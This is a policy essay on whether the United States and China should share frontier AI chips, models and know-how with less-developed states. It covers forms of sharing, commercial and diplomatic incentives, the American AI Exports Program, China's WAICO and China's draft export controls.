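# Should Leading AI Powers Share Frontier AI with Less-Developed States? Incentives, Free-Riding and Hostile Use

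## What it means to share frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, along with the chips and know-how needed to build and run them. The United States and China make nearly all of it. Other states get it mostly from American or Chinese companies, and their access depends on what those companies offer and what the two governments allow. A leading state must therefore decide how much of the technology to let each interested country have, and on what terms. The provider is the leading state, or a company under its jurisdiction, that supplies the technology. The recipient is the state that receives it and could not soon build an equivalent itself.

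### Leaders and recipients

The United States leads China by a wide margin in computing power and private investment, but only slightly in the performance of its best models. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States took 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model just 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. Either power can therefore offer a recipient state a strong model, but the United States has far more hardware to offer with it.

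Companies make many of the decisions about sharing frontier AI. The seven models with the highest estimates of training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, according to Our World in Data, although about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, points out that private firms choose what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Governments have a narrower power over inputs, mainly through export controls on chips. So when people speak of "America" sharing AI, the actor is sometimes a company, sometimes a government department, and often both.

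The recipients include rich countries as well as poor ones. The World Bank classifies economies by national income per head, and its high-income threshold is now $14,375, as Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification 2026* (2026) lists. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is still below that threshold, in the upper-middle-income group, according to UDLAP's *Mapped*. Qatar is rich but depends on American chips. Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither has a company at the frontier.

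"Less developed" and "less advanced in AI" overlap because most recipients are low- or middle-income, but rich and poor recipients want different things. Rich recipients can pay full price and tend to want chips and a say in how they are used. Poor recipients may lack basics such as reliable internet access, and free use of a model is worth little to them until a network is built. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and that only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

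### Six things a provider can share

Forms of sharing differ most in how far the provider can take them back. The forms, ordered from easiest to hardest to end, are money, applications, hosted access, chips in a data centre abroad, open weights, and finally training methods and skilled people.

Money comes first because it carries no AI capability and the provider can stop future payments, though it can't recover past ones. The recipient can spend the money on anything, including things unrelated to AI, and the provider sees little of how it is spent. Dennis and colleagues describe several channels. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends abroad. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would pledge to give away part of any profits above a very high level. The obstacle is political. In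 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 percent of national income for aid.

An application is a finished product for a particular job, for example in a clinic, in a school or on a farm. The recipient gets the service but not the means to build others like it. The provider pays to adapt and run the product but takes on fairly little risk because, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* (an essay on what the US government might offer other states) observes, narrow models are easier to evaluate than general ones. The provider can monitor the application's use and switch it off if it runs on the provider's servers, but can do little more than withhold updates if it runs on the recipient's machines.

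With hosted access, the recipient uses a general model that stays on the provider's computers. The recipient's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). The recipient gets most of the model's capabilities but not its weights, the trained numerical parameters that make up the model. The provider can log requests, filter answers, slow the service down, offer a model one to three generations old, or end access. The power to end access protects the provider but leaves a recipient that relies on the service vulnerable. The provider's control is also incomplete, because a user can train a rival model on the answers.

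Each request to a hosted model also uses computing power, which somebody has to pay for. Early in 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that a month of moderate use of one leading model cost about $18, roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, so these shares describe only that period.

A halfway arrangement is to transfer the model to a licensed organisation in a partner state, which would then serve local users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which sketches an American-led partnership of allied states, allows for this as well as direct API access. Users would notice little difference between the two, but under a transfer the weights would be subject to another government's law, and the provider would depend on the host to see how they were used.

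Chips abroad give the recipient more freedom, because with enough of them it can run or adapt any model it can obtain, or train its own. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) describes a large example. (US agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.) The United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar buys the chips, but the United States gives up some control and scarce hardware that its own developers might have used.

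How much control the United States gives up depends on who runs the chips. The larger share of the Qatari chips resembles hosted access, because an American operator can refuse a customer or close an account. For QAI's share, Washington relies on the deal's conditions, which cover physical and remote access and require checks on who the customers are. It can monitor compliance and refuse later shipments, but it cannot easily get delivered chips back.

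Someone can also use a chip remotely, without the chip being moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US export rule of November 2026, requires a licence for chips bound for any foreign data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a raised risk of diversion, the passing of technology to a user or purpose the provider did not approve. The rule largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

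Once a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. The recipient gets a private copy that it can adapt to its own languages and needs, and the Indian government has made open-weight models a core part of its AI programme. The developer loses some fees, can no longer see how people use the model, and cannot be sure that its safeguards stay in place. Running the model at scale still takes chips, which a poor recipient may not have. The developer can also keep its next model closed, so that the published one slowly falls behind.

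Knowledge of how to train a frontier model, along with the people who have done it, is the hardest thing to take back once shared. Companies rarely publish everything another developer would need to repeat a training run, because that information is the core of their business, but people who have worked on one carry some of it with them. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States each year has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, so more of this expertise may settle elsewhere without any decision by the US government. Poor countries struggle to keep the researchers they train. By one count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. An engineer who knows how to train a large model also can't do it without the chips and the data, so the form of sharing that is hardest to revoke may be among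 the weakest in the short run.

Dennis and colleagues instead group the options by the stage of production at which sharing takes place. The first option is to share resources: computing power, data, technical talent and information about training. This does most to help a country build its own AI, but it also raises the most serious security concerns. The second is to share access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open models. This spares the recipient the cost of development but can give more people a dangerous capability. The third is to share financial proceeds, which gives recipients the most freedom to choose but asks companies or taxpayers to give money away. This grouping helps show who would have to act, but it is less useful for judging risk because "access" includes both hosted systems, which a provider can quickly shut off, and open weights, which it cannot take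 back.

### Benefits and power

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall* narrows the term to sharing that leaves the balance between provider and recipient largely unchanged. Power sharing gives another state technology, security capabilities or control rights that significantly strengthen its position. Control rights give that state a real say in decisions such as whether to build or deploy a system. The essay counts monitored use of an American model as benefit sharing, and unmonitored use of the best American models as power sharing.

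The essay describes the line between benefits and power as fuzzy. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a very large payment that the provider can never withdraw starts to look like power. Similarly, a seat on an advisory group is a courtesy, but it becomes a form of power if the group gets a vote.

How large a transfer is also depends on what it is compared with. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the more than 60 very large AI data centres tracked by Epoch AI have, or will have once built, the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total equivalent to around 44 million H100s. If each of Qatar's 300,000 chips did the work of five H100s, the deal would add up to a little over 3 percent of that total. This would barely change Qatar's position relative to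 the United States, but it could considerably change its position relative to its neighbours, which a definition that compares only provider and recipient leaves out.

A provider sharing the benefits of AI usually wants to be able to stop. But a state that gives up something large in return, such as its own frontier programme, will want a commitment the provider can't cancel, since a revocable promise is a poor return for a sacrifice that is hard to reverse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, describes placing a model on other states' devices so that no one could retract it and those states could use it in full privacy. This is meant to keep any one state from pulling too far ahead.

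### Sharing and selling

Most AI crosses borders through ordinary sales. In January 2025 OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from only seven United Nations members and parts of Ukraine, and Anthropic withheld Claude from nine members. Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection, based on this wide availability, that benefit-sharing policies may be redundant if markets spread AI widely and quickly.

The objection is strongest for consumer chatbots and weakest for chips and for models that are not on sale. Where a chip export needs a licence, the government decides whether to share by granting or refusing it. Companies may also withhold powerful models that are easy to misuse, leaving states to settle among themselves whether a foreign government should get one. Markets also don't serve people who can't pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that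 everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and that a mere opportunity to benefit does not satisfy it. They keep this claim separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, so their argument supports benefit sharing much more directly than power sharing.

A sale that a government promotes falls between an ordinary sale and a gift. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department picked 33 groups of companies whose AI packages American diplomats will offer to foreign governments from a "menu". Packages that a buyer chooses get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) proposes judging such help by its additionality, meaning whether federal support changes what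 happens. The first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that American firms already served, so by this test it looks like an ordinary sale. A deal counts as deliberate transfer to the extent that the state has changed who gets the technology, how much they get, or on what terms.

### How a transfer can turn out

A provider that shares frontier AI faces three broad outcomes. The recipient may reciprocate with money, market access, minerals, data, votes, security cooperation or restraint. It may free-ride, taking the benefit without giving what the provider expected in return. Or it may turn hostile and use the technology against the provider or its allies, or let someone else do so. A recipient can also shift between these, for instance after a change of government. A provider that hosts the model can respond to such a shift, but one that has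 handed over weights or training methods needs its initial judgment of the recipient to stay correct for as long as the technology is useful.

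## Why a leading state might share

A leading state can gain from sharing frontier AI in five main ways: its firms earn money, its technology becomes the standard, other governments support it diplomatically, their dependence gives it leverage, and they help it enforce its rules. These gains can work against each other. Offering AI cheaply and openly wins market share but leaves the state little to bargain with, and threatening to cut off one customer gives all the others a reason to find a second supplier. There is also a moral case for sharing, which is strongest for the countries that can offer the least in return.

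### Sales and scale

The simplest exchange is technology for money. The U.S. Department of Commerce values the chips it will let Qatar buy at tens of billions of dollars. Firms can spend this revenue on the next generation of chips and models, which helps the provider stay ahead. Likewise, according to an analysis in Lawfare, export controls act as a tax on the companies that American technological leadership depends on, because they close off billions of dollars of business in China.

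The incentive to share models comes from scale, because a firm bears most of the cost before the first sale. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $4 a month to serve to each user. At a price of $6, the firm gains $2 a month from every extra user. Paying for the training would take about 42 million such users for a year, but if richer customers have already paid for it, the $2 is profit. A firm can therefore profit by selling cheaply in poor countries, provided its rich customers can't buy at the lower price.

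This reasoning does not hold when computing power is scarce. If every chip is in use, the firm loses $14 a month by serving the $6 customer instead of someone who would pay $20. The company also keeps the revenue from sales, while the public and allied countries bear most of the harm if the chips reach a hostile military. Revenue explains sharing with the Gulf far better than sharing with the poorest countries, such as Ethiopia, which buy too little for it to be much of a motive.

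### Standards and switching costs

A provider may offer good terms now to sell more later. Once a ministry has trained its staff on a system, moved its data there and built software around it, leaving becomes expensive. If switching to a rival would cost $50 million and save $8 million a year, the ministry would need just over six years to recover the cost, so it would stay if it planned only five years ahead.

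*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a study of American policy that draws on dozens of interviews, finds that the case for moving early is strongest in cloud computing and AI-enabled software. Industry sources gave moving early as one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates. The partnership would help spread American technology in emerging markets where Chinese companies might otherwise establish themselves first. A model that customers reach through an API is probably easier to replace than cloud services or AI-enabled software, since a developer can often send the same requests to a competitor.

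The provider may also hope that its rules will spread with its products. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article, argues that the governance assumptions built into a system tend to outlast the original contract. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* goes further and predicts that the spread of American standards will determine whose values prevail. The first claim is more plausible. Data formats and default privacy settings do persist, but a government can still use American servers for censorship.

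Lock-in is also hard to achieve when the buyer expects it. France put its Health Data Hub, a government store of health data, on Microsoft's cloud. After years of controversy over whether the US government could access the data, France switched to a domestic vendor, according to Just Security. A poorer state may have no domestic vendor to switch to, which gives it more reason to hesitate before signing.

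### Diplomatic support

Technology deals can also win goodwill, votes and security cooperation. President Trump was in Manila in November 2026 for a state visit and a regional summit, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (2026) presented the resulting agreements as supporting both American jobs and American diplomatic leadership. The Next Web's *US will build 'Super Intelligence' clouds for the Philippines and Malaysia* (2026) lists the AI items. American firms are to supply the Philippines and Malaysia with "sovereign clouds", which are computing services controlled by the state that uses them. The Philippine defence department committed $63 million to modernise its cloud with American suppliers and announced a $37 million contract for AI support to its missions. Brunei planned a data centre worth nearly $1 billion.

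The Philippines is an American treaty ally, and a defence cloud from American suppliers may help the two militaries work together. But AI was a minor part of the trip's deals by value. The deals came to more than $17 billion, of which $12 billion was an order for Boeing aircraft.

A promise of diplomatic support is hard to enforce. No contract can oblige a government to vote with the provider for ten years, and the government will already have the data centre by then. The provider may also have promised less than it seems, since several of the technology items in Southeast Asia were intentions, negotiations or offers. Favouring some states can also offend others. One industry source warned Winter-Levy that country-by-country deals and chip quotas could become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusts each government.

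Refusing to share also carries diplomatic risks. India and the UAE have tentatively joined international work on AI safety, and supporters of wider exports fear that both would lose interest if the United States restricted their access. In such cases, the benefit of sharing is continued cooperation, which is easy to overlook because nothing visibly changes.

### Leverage from dependence

When a recipient's banks, hospitals and ministries rely on the provider's systems, the provider can demand concessions by threatening to withdraw service. The recipient will concede if losing the service would hurt more than the concession, and if it believes that the provider would carry out the threat and wouldn't later demand more.

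Each of these conditions can fail. A recipient with another supplier loses less from a cut-off, and *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that poorer countries are gaining choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. A cut-off also hurts the provider's own firms, so the recipient may doubt that it will happen. If it does, every other customer learns that its own access could be cut off too. The US government's 18-day suspension of access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 showed that Washington can change a supply decision overnight.

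A provider gets the most from recipients' dependence by rarely making threats. But recipients know this restraint is voluntary, and a change of government could end it.

### Help with enforcement

A provider can trade access for help in keeping the technology away from others. The clearest example is G42, which had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft obtained all the licences to ship components for their partnership. The United States got a verifiable change before it released the hardware. Deals in which the hardware goes first depend much more on trust.

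Threats can supplement rewards. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its November 2026 rule that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the American export control system. This may persuade a government that has been ignoring evasion. It is less effective with a government that lacks the inspectors to trace servers through its ports and warehouses, which may need training and money more.

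Compliance with safety rules is harder to check. A recipient can pass a law on incident reporting within months, but the provider will learn whether anyone follows it only when an incident occurs. Physical security at a data centre is easier to inspect, so it makes a better condition for a deal.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

Winter-Levy sorts American thinking into three strategies that weigh these gains against the risks differently. The study calls the groupings crude, and the same person may want controls on chips but not on software.

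A strategy of control would keep the most advanced chips, large computing clusters and model weights within a small group of allies. Members would include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps other advanced democracies. The strategy would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE and, by the same standard, almost every low-income country.

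The case for control is strongest if AI is about to transform military and economic power, because even a short lead would then be worth a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that this could happen within a few years. If it does, a data centre in the Gulf would be a major strategic asset on foreign soil. The host could steal model weights from it or seize it, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Sharing could also add more states to the race at the frontier, leaving every developer less time for safety tests.

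Critics answer that control drives customers to rivals and funds the rivals' growth. After facing restrictions on American chips, Saudi Arabia expanded its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup. American controls on commercial satellites may also have helped foreign space industries. The strategy also works only if no one else can supply the technology being withheld. In 2024 China made too few advanced chips to meet even its own needs, but Winter-Levy did not expect that to last.

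Under a strategy of diffusion, the United States would export its AI quickly and widely, including open models, with few or no controls on software. Supporters tend to think AI is more like electricity than the atomic bomb. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that general-purpose technologies affect the balance of power slowly, through broad use across the economy. If they are right, a state gains much more from having many industries use an invention well than from hoarding it. On this account, Britain's attempt to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms and gave other countries an advantage.

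The main problem with diffusion is that it is hard to reverse. If change comes quickly after all, the provider will already have placed chips and weights where it can't control them. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because a state needs decades to rebuild its economy around a new technology but may need only one good cyberattack tool to do damage. Many of the loudest supporters are companies that would profit from the sales. That doesn't make them wrong, but they would not bear all the harm from a mistake.

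A leading state that used AI access as leverage would bargain country by country. The analysts Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe favour a narrow version, in which the provider asks only for measures related to AI safety and security. Recipients might report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, check who rents their data centres and keep a register of advanced chips. The broad version links AI to the rest of foreign policy. The United States could ask a government to drop Huawei, stop military exercises with China, host American forces or support American positions at the United Nations.

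Leverage is attractive because the provider gets something specific in return. But a provider that asks too little gives away a strategic technology for minor concessions, and one that asks too much may lose the customer to China. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for its G42 licences, and according to Emirati sources the Chinese government cited the delays as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. The narrow version of leverage seems safer, because a recipient will make only so many concessions, and a provider that uses its bargaining power to win votes may have little left when it needs inspections.

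The strategies of control, diffusion and leverage differ mainly in their assumptions about how soon AI will transform national power and how easily a rival could replace the provider's technology. Control makes sense if the change is close and rivals can't offer a substitute, while diffusion makes sense if the change is slow and they can. Leverage requires a scarce product and enough time to negotiate.

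In practice the United States has mixed all three. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports despite its name, as an attempt to balance control, promotion of American products and bargaining power. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, announced its end in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Its own policy is just as mixed. In one week of November 2026, the White House announced the sovereign cloud for Malaysia's government and the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed its new licence requirement on chips bound for Malaysia. The two decisions are compatible because American companies are exempt from the requirement, so Malaysia can get the computing power more easily if an American firm holds the chips.

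### The American AI Exports Program

The United States promotes AI abroad mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which the government now calls the American SI Exports Program. President Trump ordered its creation on 23 July 2025. His order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gives two policy aims, neither of which concerns development in the recipient country: to extend American leadership in AI, and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

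The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which cover everything a customer needs to put AI to work. Each package must have five layers:

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or education

A health ministry, for example, could buy computing power, a way to organise its patient records, a model to work with them, protection against intruders and an application for its clinics, or only some of these. As Stan describes it, the package from the American software company Salesforce runs on the company's own cloud and uses its Informatica software to manage data. Customers build AI agents with models from Salesforce or other companies.

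The rules for the packages favour American suppliers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), an American company must lead each consortium. A package meets the test for American content if at least 51 percent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Companies controlled by China or another "country of concern" can't join, and the government will not select a package that uses their open-weight models. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only by special exception and only in its home country. This exception gives a limited opportunity to recipients that want to build up their own AI industries.

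Besides faster export reviews and financing referrals, selected firms may receive introductions to foreign officials and diplomatic backing for particular deals. The order also directs agencies to use loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies where the law allows. Selection guarantees neither this support nor a buyer. Most of the financial tools lower the cost or risk of a purchase without paying for it. A loan guarantee may get a poor country a better interest rate, but the country still has to repay the loan.

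Companies showed plenty of interest. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications in July 2026. The Commerce Department chose 33 packages in November, led by only 19 companies because several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

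Neither the July statement nor the reports of the November selection give the number of packages aimed at poor countries. A count would be difficult because applicants could name a country, a region or the whole world as their required target market, and they did not need a buyer. A package for "global" sale, for example, is open to Ethiopia even if nobody designed it for that country.

Under the programme's selection rules, officials consider whether a package meets the requirements, advances the order's aims, protects national security and follows good cybersecurity standards. They do not have to consider the buyer's income. Applicants could choose whether to include staff training and whether to address electricity and telecommunications, which a poor country often needs before it can use the rest. The Southeast Asian deals went to Brunei, which is rich, and to the Philippines and Malaysia,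 which are middle-income. A low-income country may still benefit, but the programme gives American firms no particular reason to seek one out.

### Does the programme change anything?

Before applications closed, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in Just Security that the programme might mostly take credit for deals that American firms would have made anyway. The call for proposals listed no priority countries and left "national interest" undefined, so companies would naturally propose markets they already knew, such as South Korea, the site of the first project. Winter-Levy and Tawil wanted the Commerce Department to publish a list of large, strategically important countries that might otherwise adopt Chinese systems. They also wanted each company to say what was blocking a deal and how federal help would remove the obstacle.

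The call for proposals predates this criticism but comes closest to addressing it. It favors proposals for markets where demand exists and American engagement can "materially influence" a choice between American technology and a rival's. This is close to the additionality test, but it is only a preference, and the department can select a package for any foreign market.

Defenders of the programme mostly argue that the goal is worth the risk of waste. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls the programme "ambitious and essential" because Chinese firms already sell simple packages to less experienced customers. The Washington Examiner article stresses that early contracts become harder to undo over time, though it concedes that American export promotion has a mixed record. These are good reasons to have a programme, but they don't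 show that this one picks the right deals.

A later change addresses part of the criticism. On 30 November 2026 the department was due to open a second route for companies pursuing a specific deal, which would need to supply only the layers the customer wants. It is easier to judge what federal help would add when there is an actual buyer and a known obstacle. But Winter-Levy and Tawil point out a problem that changing the application process cannot solve. The deals that most need government help are also the most likely to lack a sustainable business case, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are the ones that most want to keep ties with both China and the United States.

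### The case from duty

The incentives discussed so far all depend on the provider getting something in return. A moral duty to share would apply even if the provider gained nothing, although the cost and danger of sharing would still limit what the duty requires. People base this duty on development, fairness or self-determination, and each basis implies a different kind of sharing.

The development argument holds that a provider ought to help if it can greatly improve people's health, schooling or income at small cost to itself. Some AI meets this condition, because serving one more clinic costs little once the model exists. But the duty is to help, and AI is only one way to do that. A clinic without reliable electricity may gain more from solar panels than from a diagnostic model. The argument therefore supports sharing useful applications, and often giving money, much more than it supports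 sharing advanced chips. It also gives priority to the poorest countries, whereas the provider's interests favour large markets and contested states.

Fairness gives recipients a claim that doesn't depend on how poor they are. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim to material benefit is one version. Other grounds are more specific to AI. Developers train models on text and images that people all over the world produced, mostly without payment, and people everywhere are exposed to the risks. A state that uses export controls to stop others from buying chips also owes them either a good justification or some compensation, because it is obstructing them, not just declining to help.

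Developers paid for the research and took the financial risk. That is a reason for them to keep a large share of the gains, but it is hard to see why it would entitle them to all of them. The more difficult question is what form a fair share for less-developed states should take. A fund that paid out AI profits might satisfy their claim without transferring any technology.

Payments would not satisfy someone who cares mainly about self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs. If a country's schools, courts and tax offices come to rely on AI, whoever sets the terms of service influences how the country works. On this view, recipients need some control over the AI as well as a good service, for example through open weights, local data centres or a choice of suppliers. Providers find these forms of sharing the hardest to take back, so self-determination conflicts with the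 provider's security much more than development does.

The right to self-determination belongs to a people, however, and a government may use AI against its own people. Giving surveillance tools to a dictatorship does not advance that right. A provider could instead support applications for the country's clinics and schools while refusing to supply its interior ministry. Hosted access lets the provider make this distinction, but it denies the recipient the local control that a freer country could reasonably ask for.

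### Would markets do it anyway?

The objection that markets may make benefit sharing redundant also applies to the duty. If companies already spread the benefits, the duty requires little more than letting them sell. This objection has considerable merit, because falling prices and low serving costs let companies reach more customers, and Winter-Levy and Tawil think American AI can compete on its merits in most of the contested markets.

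Markets do less well where a product has to be adapted for people with little money. Suppose a firm must spend $2 million to make a model work reliably in a minority language, and earns $1 a month from each paying user after costs. It would recover its money in 20 months with 100,000 paying users, but would need more than 33 years with 5,000. In the second case the firm won't do the work, even if millions of speakers who can't pay would benefit.

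Public services have a similar problem. A tool that helps nurses catch infections early also protects people who never visit the clinic, but the company selling it can't charge them, so it will tend to invest less in the tool than its value to the country would justify. Missing internet connections and refused chip licences also limit what markets can do.

These gaps justify some help, but not every programme meant to fill them. Public money can support a project that nobody uses, or drive out a local firm that was about to offer the same service. Donors can reduce both risks by paying only for what the market leaves out, such as language data or rural connections, and letting recipients choose the supplier. That would serve development and self-determination better than a subsidy tied to American products, but it would give the donor less of what it wants, because recipients might choose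 a Chinese model.

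## How a rival supplier changes the choice

A recipient that would prefer an American model may settle for a Chinese one if Washington refuses to supply it. Withholding therefore protects a provider only if the recipient can't get a comparable model elsewhere. Otherwise the recipient gets much the same capability, and the provider loses the sale and anything it might have asked for in return.

### What a second supplier does to the price

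Suppose an American package would bring a health ministry benefits worth $100 million a year. With no other supplier, the ministry would give as much as $100 million a year for it, in money or concessions. Now suppose a Chinese package would bring benefits worth $80 million a year at a price of $30 million a year. The ministry would gain $50 million by choosing it, so it would give at most $50 million for the American one. If the Chinese supplier cut its price to $10 million, that limit would fall to $30 million.

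The cost of meeting political demands comes out of the same allowance. If Washington also wants the ministry to remove its Huawei equipment, which would cost $20 million a year, the ministry will pay only $10 million on top of that. The American supplier can still win the contract because its product is better, but Washington can't ask for much.

For security, too, withholding a model prevents only the harm a recipient could do with it beyond what the best substitute allows. Refusing to supply a model that writes slightly better school lessons than a free one prevents almost no harm. Refusing to supply a model that can find software flaws no other model can find prevents much more, but only until a rival catches up. If the rival is six months behind, defenders gain six months to repair their systems.

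Refusing to share can also leave the provider worse off than sharing would. A hosted American model comes with logs and filters, and a recipient that switches to an open-weight model escapes both. But a substitute is useful only if the rival keeps supplying and improving it, so China's willingness to share matters a great deal to American policy.

### What China offers poorer states

China's main offer is open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, explains the strategy in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the European research institute CEIAS. She says China hopes to make open-weight systems the global default, especially in countries where cost matters more than a small gain in performance. Widespread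 free models would also reduce what American companies can charge for theirs.

China's offer of infrastructure is more limited. Its firms sell AI packages and enter joint ventures abroad, but China is short of computing power itself. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, while every advanced chip China sends abroad is one its own developers can't use. China can therefore share models much more easily than hardware.

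The Chinese government also promises training and finished applications. President Xi Jinping announced three commitments on 17 July 2026, as Li (2026), in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, reports:

- 5,000 places for developing countries on AI training courses and seminars over five years
- AI application centres set up with six groups of states, including the African Union, the League of Arab States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
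- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI

These are modest. Even if all 1,000 training places a year went to the 37 other founding members of China's new AI organisation, each country would get about 27, and these are for seminars rather than degrees. MAZU could save lives in a country with poor storm warnings, but it is a single-purpose application and gives the recipient little ability to build other systems.

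### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China created to promote cooperation on AI, mainly with developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 along with a 13-point plan for global AI governance (Carnegie, 2026). A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The signatories included China, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight more countries that joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

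The agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Any state can join, and the council can admit other states as observers. The founding principles include respect for national sovereignty and a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

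Members take on few obligations. The published summaries describe shared aims and an institution to pursue them, but they specify no amount of chips or money that China must supply and nothing that members must buy. Joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development, according to Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report on the organisation's plans. A government can therefore join without giving up American technology.

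Joining WAICO still gives a state a formal seat, which buying a product through the American AI Exports Program does not. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The seat's value will depend on whether the council controls a budget and can overrule China, WAICO's host and most powerful member.

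WAICO has delivered little so far. In November 2026 China became the first country to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. WAICO had 38 founding members by then. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, sees it mostly as a framework for work that China already does with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. China's open-weight models are the clearest example of what it has already delivered, and they reached users without WAICO.

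### China's own limits on sharing

In a July speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Four days later, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu how to limit transfers of technology overseas, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

On 16 October, China's government published draft export controls that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. The draft also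 lists methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed components.

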